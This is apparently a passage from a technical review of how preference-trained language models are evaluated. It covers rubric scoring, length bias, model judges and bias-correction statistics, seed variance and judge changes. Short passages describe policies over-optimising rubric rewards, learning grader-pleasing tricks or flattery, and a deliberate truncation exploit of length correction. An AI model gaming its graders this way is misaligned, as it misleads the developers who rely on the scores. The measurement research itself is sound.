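A total score can also mislead when the criteria cover some qualities better than others. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean marked 24 essays by language models and six by students, using 16 criteria worth 100 points. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, though with only six student essays the size of the gap is very uncertain. The gap came largely from form and organisation, where many marks were close to the maximum. Student essays came first or tied for first on both creativity criteria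 and on natural phrasing, the qualities on which the three markers agreed least. As in *MKA*, the criteria that are easiest to mark consistently don't cover much of what people disagree about.

The weights are another weak point. *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench's physicians for giving no explicit reason for valuing one item above another. Adding up points also lets several minor strengths offset a dangerous omission. *ClinConsensus* limits this by giving no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, but its score then can't show an improvement from five criteria to nine.

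Pairwise comparison can detect qualities that nobody listed as criteria. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a test in which attorneys ranked answers written at three levels of quality. Comparing the answers in pairs recovered that order better than scoring them against criteria did. The review still recommends criteria as the default for legal assessment, because someone who disputes a mark can check how the grader reached it. That is a good reason in an examination, but sensitivity to unlisted qualities may matter more to a developer who wants to know whether a new policy is slightly better.

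### Training to the list

Once developers know the criteria, they can train models to meet them, deliberately or not. The simplest way is to make answers longer, since a longer answer is more likely to include something on the list. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) adjusts scores for length to correct for this. The company ran several models at different verbosity settings and estimated that every extra 500 characters added 2.99 points, out of 100, to a HealthBench score. It now subtracts points at that rate for responses over 2,000 characters and adds points at the same rate for shorter ones.

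| HealthBench | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 1,922 | 1,514 | −408 |
| Raw score | 50.9 | 52.1 | 1.2 |
| Length-adjusted score | 51.4 | 55.0 | 3.6 |

The adjustment triples the gain. If the new model had instead written 408 characters more than the old one, with the same raw scores, the adjustment would have turned the gain of 1.2 into a loss of about 1.2. So adjusting for length can determine whether a small improvement appears. The adjustment also penalises every extra character equally, even when an answer needed the length.

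Length is easy to measure, but a policy may also learn tricks that are harder to measure, such as mentioning each likely item in passing or phrasing things to satisfy a particular grader. *SoK* reports that no model grader of this kind has yet proved robust to manipulation. If developers use the list of criteria as the reward in training, the policy can over-optimise it, as with any other reward model.

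One safeguard is to split each list of criteria at random, train on one half and report the score on the other. If the score rises by 10 points on the training criteria and by 2 on the held-out ones, most of the gain came from learning the training criteria. But the same people wrote both halves, so any quality they all overlooked will be missing from both.

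## The case for model judges with bias correction

Paying people for 4,200 judgments of every new checkpoint is impractical, but a language model can supply that many cheaply. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, had Claude models label the search results for 60,000 queries, which cost $946 with a larger model and $79 with a smaller one. At those rates, 4,200 judgments would cost about $66 or $6, though comparing long chat responses would cost somewhat more. Researchers who favour model judges propose measuring the judges' mistakes and correcting for them.

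### Random error and bias

Suppose a judge overstates a policy's win rate by $b$ on average. With $n$ judgments, the typical error of the measured win rate is about

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{1}{4n}}$$

Collecting more judgments reduces the random error in the second term but not the bias in the first. If the bias is 5 percentage points, extra judgments soon stop improving the estimate.

| Judgments | Random error | Typical total error |
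|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 4,200 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 5.0 |

Bias here means the difference between the win rate a model judge gives and the one people would give. In a set of human votes on chatbots, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that a model judge picked the same winner as the human voter 68% of the time. In figures cited by Shen and colleagues, two people agree about 73% to 76% of the time, so the judge predicted a person's vote almost as well as another person might. But a single judge applies the same quirks to every pair, so they don't cancel out as different people's quirks partly do. Researchers have found that model judges tend to favour their own writing and responses that are longer, contain lists or appear in a particular position.

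A model judge can agree closely with people and still be biased. Arawjo simulated biased judges scoring equally good systems on a five-point scale, then ran standard significance tests on the raw scores. For most measures of agreement, the tests most often found a false difference between systems when the judge's agreement with people was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. The false-finding rate returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99, because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge makes little random error. With yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but the false-finding rate could still be 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

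### Getting more from each judgment

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one, so a model judge choosing between two responses assigns a probability to each. Most evaluators record only which response won. If the judge gives the new policy's response a 51% probability on every prompt, counting wins produces a win rate of 100%, while averaging the probabilities produces 51%.

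*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using a judge's most likely score with using the mean of its score distribution, on pairs with known human preferences. In one format, the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 9. A judge might give one response a 7 with probability 0.55 and an 8 with probability 0.45, and another a 7 with probability 0.95 and an 8 with probability 0.05. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.45 and 7.05. With GPT-4o as the judge, the most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, and the human-preferred response had the higher mean in 72% of those ties.

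The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The cases combine four judges, three formats, five sets of pairs, and prompts with and without written reasoning, so they overlap heavily and aren't independent. The size of the improvement also varied. When the judges scored responses separately without reasoning first, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. When GPT-4o chose directly between two responses, its accuracy rose only from 89.7% to 90.5%.

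Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first can remove much of the information in its judgment distribution. In GPT-4o's direct choices on RewardBench, the distribution's average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it, because the model was almost certain of its verdict after writing an argument for one side. When judges scored responses and Wang and colleagues used the mean of the distribution, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. However, the smaller judges needed reasoning to choose directly between two responses. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models that always reason before answering probably gain less from averaging.

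Averaging the judge's probabilities, rather than verdicts sampled from them, also reduces random error. A sampled verdict has a variance of about 0.25. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, their variance is 0.09, and the number of prompts needed to detect a margin of 2.5 points falls from 4,200 to about 1,500. This measures the judge's preference more precisely but doesn't bring it closer to people's preferences.

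#### Swapping the order

Position bias is the easiest bias to correct. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A policy whose responses always came first would get a win rate of 60% without being any better. AlpacaEval randomises the order, which removes the bias on average but adds some noise. Wang and colleagues instead queried the judge twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. The policy in this example would get 60% in one order and 40% in the other, which averages to exactly 50%.

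Averaging the judge's probabilities across both response orders preserves more information than comparing its two verdicts. If the judge gives the new policy a win probability of 0.90 when its response comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, the verdicts conflict and the pair looks like a tie, but the average probability is 0.675.

A strong position bias weakens the signal that remains after swapping the order of the responses. Suppose the new policy's responses are better by 0.1 on the reward scale, and coming first adds a full point. The judge then picks the new policy's response 75.0% of the time when it comes first and 28.9% when it comes second, or 52.0% on average. Without position bias, the average would be 52.5%. The smaller margin raises the number of judgments needed by about 60%, and the evaluator also has to query the judge twice per pair.

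### Removing a known bias

Length bias is harder to correct than position bias because evaluators can't simply swap the lengths of two responses, and longer responses may really be better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used regression to estimate what the win rate would be if the policy's responses were as long as the anchor's.

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. In the version later corrected for length bias, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline responses and also acted as the judge, giving a probability that the tested model's response was better than the baseline. The benchmark's designers did not originally correct for length, because people in their data also preferred longer answers. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers far more than they could have exploited the same preference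 in people.

The regression predicts the judge's preference between model $m$ and anchor $b$ on prompt $x$ from three terms:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{a_m - a_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

The model term is how much better the judge rates one model than the other, apart from length and the choice of prompt.

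In the length term, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in length between the two responses and $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences. The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. The number $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. If two models are otherwise equal and $\phi = 1$, a response wins 68% of the time when it is one standard deviation longer and 72% when it is two longer.

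The prompt term accounts for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the anchor. $\gamma_x$ is the prompt's difficulty, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how much that difficulty affects this pair of models. Including the term makes the other estimates more precise.

To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term in the fitted equation to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts. The result still behaves like a win rate, since a model scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%. They estimate the prompt difficulties once from all the models on the leaderboard and fit the other parameters separately for each model, so a new entry doesn't change the older scores.

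#### What the correction achieved

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told the same models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Length-controlled, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
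| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |

The range for GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 41 points to 10, but for the last two models it hardly shrank. Some of the remaining difference may be a real difference in quality, because a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

The models in these tests are obsolete, so their scores are now useful only for demonstrating the method. They include a case of apparent gains from preference training. A Mistral model trained with DPO, which also used best-of-16 sampling, had a raw win rate of 34.9% with responses averaging 2,616 characters. GPT-4's June 2023 version had a raw win rate of 15.8% with responses averaging 1,140 characters. After the correction they were almost level, at 30.0% and 30.2%. The biggest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench uses the same idea.

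Across 38 models, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and it comes from different models rather than checkpoints of one model.

#### When lengths don't overlap

The regression needs data with a range of lengths. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that if a model's responses are always longer than the anchor's, nobody can tell from the data how good they would be at equal length.

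If every response is more than two standard deviations longer than the anchor's, $\tanh$ is close to 1 on every prompt, so the length term in the equation is practically a constant. The data then determine only the sum of the model term and $\phi$. Suppose that sum is 1. The judgments fit equally well whether it is all due to length, in which case the length-controlled win rate should be 50%, or all due to quality, in which case it should be 73%.

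D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this affected one of their own results. They fine-tuned a model on a stronger model's answers, and its responses grew by 1,883 characters on average. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, more than the win rate of the model that did best on MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers. On that test, the first model gained 2.5 points and the other gained 7.7. The gap was much smaller on a second version of the test, where they gained 5.1 and 6.0 points, so the suspicion is plausible but unproven. They suggest prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when its answer lengths don't overlap with the anchor's.

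#### Remaining ways to raise the score

A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting most answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that are good and about as long as the anchor's. The regression would attribute the bad results to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's outputs, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps $\phi$ small unless the data clearly require a large value lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. When a model's responses are all long, the same penalty pushes the estimate in the model's favour, because it attributes more of the wins to quality and less to length.

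Less contrived methods can also shift the length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits. Changing only the limit moved the model's win rate between 23% and 29%. That 6-point swing is almost as large as the median gain of about 7 points that Anand found in published comparisons.

Length correction also assumes that evaluators want to compare responses as if they were equally long. Like OpenAI's adjustment, it can therefore penalise length that an answer needed. The method corrects only for features that evaluators have thought to include. They could add a term for lists or headings, but only if they suspected that these mattered.

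### Removing a bias nobody has identified

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, estimates a judge's bias without requiring the evaluator to know why the judge is wrong. The judge compares a large number of pairs, and people compare a small random sample of them. The difference between the judge's verdicts and people's on that sample is the estimate.

Suppose a judge compares 10,000 pairs and the new policy wins 56.0%. People and the judge both compare another 500 pairs, chosen at random from the same source. People pick the new policy in 260 of these (52.0%) and the judge picks it in 285 (57.0%). The judge seems to overstate the win rate by 5 points, so subtracting 5 from 56 gives a corrected win rate of 51.0%.

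The correction has its own random error because it comes from only 500 pairs. Suppose the judge and people disagree on 161 of them, about the rate in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*. The standard error of the corrected win rate is then 2.6 points, which is larger than the 2.2 points from the 500 human votes alone. Plain prediction-powered inference relies fully on the judge, and this judge isn't reliable enough for that.

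A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = \underbrace{\bar{Y}}_{\text{people, 500 pairs}} + \lambda\,\Big(\underbrace{\bar{J}_{\text{large}}}_{\text{judge, 10,000 pairs}} - \underbrace{\bar{J}_{\text{small}}}_{\text{judge, 500 pairs}}\Big)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the plain method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight depends on how closely those verdicts track people's. Here it is about 0.34, which gives an estimate of $52.0 + 0.34 \times (56.0 - 57.0)$, or 51.7%.

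An older correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, works with the judge's error rates. Let $q_1$ be how often the judge picks the new policy when people do, and $q_0$ how often it picks the old policy when people do. If the judge gives the new policy a win rate of $p$, the corrected win rate is

$$\frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, the judge agrees with people on 192 of the 260 pairs where they prefer the new policy, and on 147 of the 240 where they prefer the old one. So $q_1$ is 0.74 and $q_0$ is 0.61.

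| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 56.0% | 0.5 points |
| People alone | 52.0% | 2.2 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 51.0% | 2.6 |
| PPI++ | 51.7% | 2.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 49.2% | 6.1 |

An evaluator using only the judge's scores would conclude that the new policy is better. With any of the other methods, the evaluator could not distinguish the policy's win rate from 50%.

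These corrections require people to label a random sample. The evaluator must not use the same labels to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per system. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes the random-sampling requirement by letting evaluators choose which models people compare next based on earlier votes.

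The corrected figure also estimates only what people prefer, so it would reproduce the approval Wen's raters gave to wrong answers, even if the judge had detected the mistakes.

#### Tests on real votes

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the corrections on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same responses. They then gave each method a random 10% of the human votes, and repeated this 1,000 times. Their 90% intervals should contain the true win rate in 90% of repetitions.

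For three of the six combinations of judge and rival, the judge's uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate. When GPT-5.2 judged Claude against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they nearly always did, because the judge's errors in the two directions happened to cancel. An evaluator without human votes couldn't have known which case applied. With PPI++, the intervals contained the true win rate close to 90% of the time for every combination.

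The corrected intervals, however, were 27 to 30 points wide, too wide to detect a small gain. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given narrower intervals, about 23 to 26 points wide by the ordinary formula. In this test, the correction prevented false confidence, but the judge's extra verdicts seem to have added no precision. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing.

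#### A hidden gain and a false one

Bias correction can reveal a hidden gain as well as remove a false one. Arawjo simulated a developer who adds style rules to a writing assistant that make its feedback shorter and better. The true improvement was 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge scored shorter feedback lower, which almost exactly cancelled the gain. On 60 pairs, the judge's scores changed by −0.08 points, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98. After correction with 15 human-scored pairs, the estimate was +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

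Arawjo designed the example so that the bias would cancel the gain. Correction changed the verdict in only about 63% of 60 repetitions. The small human sample was enough because the judge otherwise tracked human scores closely, with an agreement of 0.83. Chat preferences are rarely such a reliable signal.

A second example was based on real essays by students learning English. Six model judges together found significant differences between essays on different topics, but trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed none. Arawjo then corrected the judges' scores with 30 human labels per topic and repeated this with 300 random samples. The main test gave a false finding 5% of the time, which was the intended rate.

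### Reusing error rates from another model

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to later policies can go badly wrong. An evaluator might do this because collecting new human labels for every policy is expensive. The Rogan-Gladen formula also appears to allow it, because the error rates it uses describe the judge rather than the policy.

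The formula divides by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for a judge that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. Any mismatch between the borrowed error rates and the correct ones is therefore multiplied by $1/J$. If $J$ is 0.2 and the numerator is off by 3 points, the corrected result is off by 15 points.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($J$ = 0.09) but did better on Qwen's ($J$ = 0.38).

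| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse, yet still gave an interval that implied high confidence. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the lead. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the judge's error rates for them looked similar, but using shared error rates still produced a significant lead for Qwen. Fiedler advises evaluators to report $J$ for each model, but a good value doesn't guarantee a sound comparison.

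Preference optimisation changes the responses that the judge has to assess. If a policy learns to flatter, the judge's error rates measured on the old policy's plainer answers may not apply to the new ones. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) tries to rank a new model without any human comparisons, by estimating how each judge's departure from human preferences varies with features such as length and formatting. This accounts for new responses that are longer or have more lists, but a new habit that the features don't capture could still bias the ranking.

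### Why the human sample sets the limit

Human votes remain the scarce ingredient even when judge verdicts are almost free. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. With $m$ human votes and $N$ pairs in total, PPI++ is as precise as a purely human test with

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2\,(1-m/N)}$$

votes. In the example with 500 human votes, $\rho^2$ is only 0.13, although the judge and people agree 68% of the time. The 500 votes therefore count as 568. The judge's 10,000 verdicts are worth 68 human votes.

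Divekar found the same pattern in search results. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries labelled by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50, but about 19 more human labels would have done the same. Adding 3,000 judge-labelled queries worked nearly as well as adding 60,000. The method can still be worthwhile when differences are large. With 100 human labels and 8,400 judge labels, it ranked three versions of a live search system in an order that a later A/B test confirmed.

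Arawjo suggests a judge is worth using when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, but not when it is below 0.2. The table shows how many human votes an evaluator would need to detect a true win rate of 52.5% with 90% power, given unlimited judge verdicts. It assumes the judge errs equally often in both directions.

| Judge's agreement with individual votes | $\rho^2$ | Human votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | | 4,200 |
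| 68% | 0.13 | 3,660 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 3,150 |
| 82% | 0.41 | 2,480 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1,510 |

Because people disagree with one another, even a perfect judge can't reach the bottom of this table. It could predict exactly what share of people would prefer each response, but not which of those people will cast the next vote. If two people agree with probability $a$, and the overall vote is close to even, the highest possible $\rho^2$ is $2a - 1$. When people agree 73% of the time, that limit is 0.46, barely above Arawjo's threshold for a useful judge.

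Even with the perfect judge, an evaluator would therefore still need about 2,270 human votes to confirm a win rate of 52.5%. The judge's verdicts would already be correct, but the evaluator could only establish that they were unbiased by checking them against human votes. Those votes have to be on the new policy's responses, so the next checkpoint needs a new sample of votes.

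## What happens when reported gains are tested again

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method beats DPO by 4 points, and another team repeats the test. If the original test was too small, the two results should differ by about as much as chance allows. The average over more runs should then settle at a stable figure, usually a smaller one, and a different judge should reverse only close comparisons. If the standard used to score the models is unreliable, the gain should reappear whenever the judge and prompts stay the same, but a different judge could reverse it by more than chance can explain.

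The proposed metrics lead to further predictions. If reward needs to be measured against divergence, some policies should win more often but lose other abilities because of over-optimisation. If fixed answers are more reliable, rankings should be steadier on tests with an answer key. If human votes can correct a model judge's bias, different judges should disagree before the correction and agree after it.

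### Repeating the training

Chance affects training as well as testing. The random seed determines, for example, the order of the training pairs, so a new seed produces a slightly different model. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and with 19 variants of it, using five seeds for each. The training pairs and the 1,319 test questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers.

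The more methods a researcher compares, the more likely one is to look better by luck. If all 19 variants were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A variant then needs a p-value below 0.0026, where the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good.

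| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

None of the 11 variants that scored above DPO passed the corrected test. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse.

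This doesn't show that the other methods are equal. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points before the correction and −2 to 10 after it. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is typical of these methods, a true lead of 4 points would pass the corrected test only about one time in four. The lead would need to be about 7 points to have an 80% chance of passing. Li states that five seeds are enough to detect a difference of 1 point, but by the usual formula it would take about 120 seeds per method.

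The task had an answer key, so these results didn't depend on anyone's judgement. They therefore support the statistical explanation and are evidence against the idea that small gains are hard to confirm only because the text is open-ended.

SimPO's poor result may also have a simple cause, which is that Li set $\beta$ too low, at 0.1. SimPO drops the reference model from the DPO loss and divides each response's log-probability by its length, so it needs a larger $\beta$ than DPO does. Meng, Xia and Chen, who introduced the method in *SimPO* (2024), recommend values between 2.0 and 2.5.

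#### Seeds that changed nothing

Li later found that the training program had not used the seed when ordering the data. Twelve of the 20 methods finished with identical training loss in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with the spread of accuracies reported for every method. The standard deviations in the table may therefore be a poor measure of how much changing the seed affects accuracy.

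After fixing the fault, Li reran several methods with three seeds each. DPO scored 48.2%, 49.4% and 49.6%, all below the 51.2% from the original runs. SimPO scored between 36.9% and 41.1%, down from 43.4%. Publishing the original figures would have overstated both methods' scores by 2 to 5 points.

The reruns also suggest that the corrected test missed a real difference. Every IPO run scored higher than every DPO run, and IPO's average lead was 3.2 points, close to its 2.6-point lead in the main comparison. Each method had only three runs, but the two results together are better evidence than either alone.

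#### Larger models and other tasks

Among the methods that learn from a fixed dataset, SimPO ranked last on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but first at 7 billion. Li concludes that the ranking of methods reverses with scale. This conclusion depends partly on how the scoring program reads an answer. The strict rule accepts an answer only in the expected format. With the flexible rule, the program extracts a number from the text whatever the format, so it can credit a correct answer that is badly formatted, but it can also pick out the wrong number.

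| Method, 7 billion parameters | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 76.4% | 80.3% |

SimPO drops from first place to fourth under the flexible rule. Each figure also comes from what is effectively a single run, so the order near the top is uncertain under either rule. Even with an answer key, researchers have to decide which responses count as giving the correct number.

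The differences between methods on GSM8K nearly vanished on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, and 0.47 points on an average of three general reasoning tests. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the ranking of the methods on MATH is almost meaningless. The gains on GSM8K were real for the kind of problem the models had trained on, but they didn't carry over to the other tests.

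#### Judgments can't replace runs

Seeds add a requirement that the earlier calculations left out. Collecting more judgments of two trained models shows more precisely which model is better. It doesn't show whether one training method is better than the other, because another seed might have reversed the result. Suppose a researcher trains $S$ models with each method and collects $n$ judgments of each model against the same anchor. If the true win rate varies between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the difference between the two methods' average win rates has a standard error of about

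$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{S}\left(\sigma_s^2 + \frac{1}{4n}\right)}$$

With $\sigma_s$ equal to 2 points, this gives the following.

| Runs per method | Judgments per run | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.8 |

Spreading 1,000 judgments over five runs is slightly better than collecting 100,000 on one run. This matters for a paper that recommends a method, but not for a developer who only wants to know which of two finished models to release.

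#### Equal tuning

Some reported gains come from tuning the new method more than the old one. Trying many settings and reporting the best result is another kind of multiple comparison. Suppose 24 settings are equally good and chance variation gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 24 will score about 3.9 points too high on average, so it will seem to beat an equally good method that the researcher ran only once.

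The choice of settings also makes a real difference to win rates. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that adjusts $\beta$ during training, and reported a length-controlled win rate of 22.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.2% for DPO. With other starting values of $\beta$, DPO's win rate was 10.4% at 0.05, 8.7% at 0.1 and 6.6% at 0.8, the last being about the same as the model before preference training. A poorly chosen $\beta$ for the DPO baseline could therefore produce an apparent gain several times larger than the 3.5 points the method added over well-tuned DPO.

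In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tuned each method in the same way, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. They tested mainly on open-ended text, using AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Many advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared, and every method did about as well as DPO or worse. The differences that remained depended mostly on whether a method's loss compares the two responses in a pair, as DPO's does, or scores each one separately.

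Like Li, they found no clear winner over DPO, but the explanation is different. Unequal tuning always favours the new method, whereas random error should favour the old one just as often. Collecting more judgments or running more seeds would not reveal the bias from unequal tuning.

Other gains persist when training is repeated. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method beat ordinary DPO by 3.9 to 4.6 points, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds. Even the smallest lead is more than nine standard errors, too large for any reasonable correction to remove.

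### Changing the judge

The largest reversal comes from models that researchers had already released. Meng, Xia and Chen applied several preference-training methods to one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *SimPO* reports that every resulting version beats the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

Two years later, Qu and colleagues could not repeat the Arena-Hard test because OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that served as the judge. They used GPT-4.1 to judge the released models instead, on the original prompts and on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Every preference-trained model scored below the starting model.

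| Model | AlpacaEval 2, original (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard v0.1, original judge | Arena-Hard v0.1, GPT-4.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.2 | 3.3 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| CPO | 10.8 | 5.8 | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 23.4 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.6 | 17.2 | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 1.1 |
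| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 12.3 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 0.5 |

On the original prompts, SimPO's lead of 20.1 points over the starting model became a deficit of 6.3 in the new scores. Those scores have 95% intervals of at most about 2 points either side, so a shortage of judgments can't explain the change. If we treat the scores as win rates and convert them with the Bradley-Terry formula, SimPO went from 2.2 reward points ahead to 0.4 behind on the original prompts, and to 1.7 behind on the v2.0 prompts.

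Most of the reversal comes from two models. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the starting model's score on the original prompts rose by 23.1 points and CPO's rose by 16.6, while the other seven models' scores moved by less than 5. Only four of the 21 pairs among those seven swapped places, and the models in each of those pairs had originally been at most 2 points apart. For these seven models, changing the judge had roughly the effect that the statistical view predicts.

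The jump by the other two is harder to explain. A more generous judge can't explain it, because that would have raised every score. CPO mixes ordinary fine-tuning into its loss, which might keep its responses similar to the starting model's, but SLiC-HF and ORPO do the same and hardly moved. The re-test also generated new responses from the released models instead of reusing stored verdicts, so differences in generation could have contributed. The result is strong evidence that the original Arena-Hard gains depend on the details of the test, but much weaker evidence that preference training made the models worse.

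#### What else differs between benchmarks

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that runs the main benchmarks with any chosen judge. The paper also describes how the original versions differ.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Usual judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Probability of a win, adjusted for length |
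| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | Five grades, after the judge writes its own answer |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini, or Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | Five grades, adjusted for length and formatting |
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | None in its usual form | GPT-4 | Mark from 1 to 10 |

The re-test on the original Arena-Hard prompts was meant to change only the judge. The v2.0 test also changed the prompts and the opponent, so we can't tell from it which change mattered. Its much stronger opponent pushed most scores close to zero, where differences between the preference-trained models are hard to see. The starting model's lead of nearly 7 points over DPO is still far outside the intervals.

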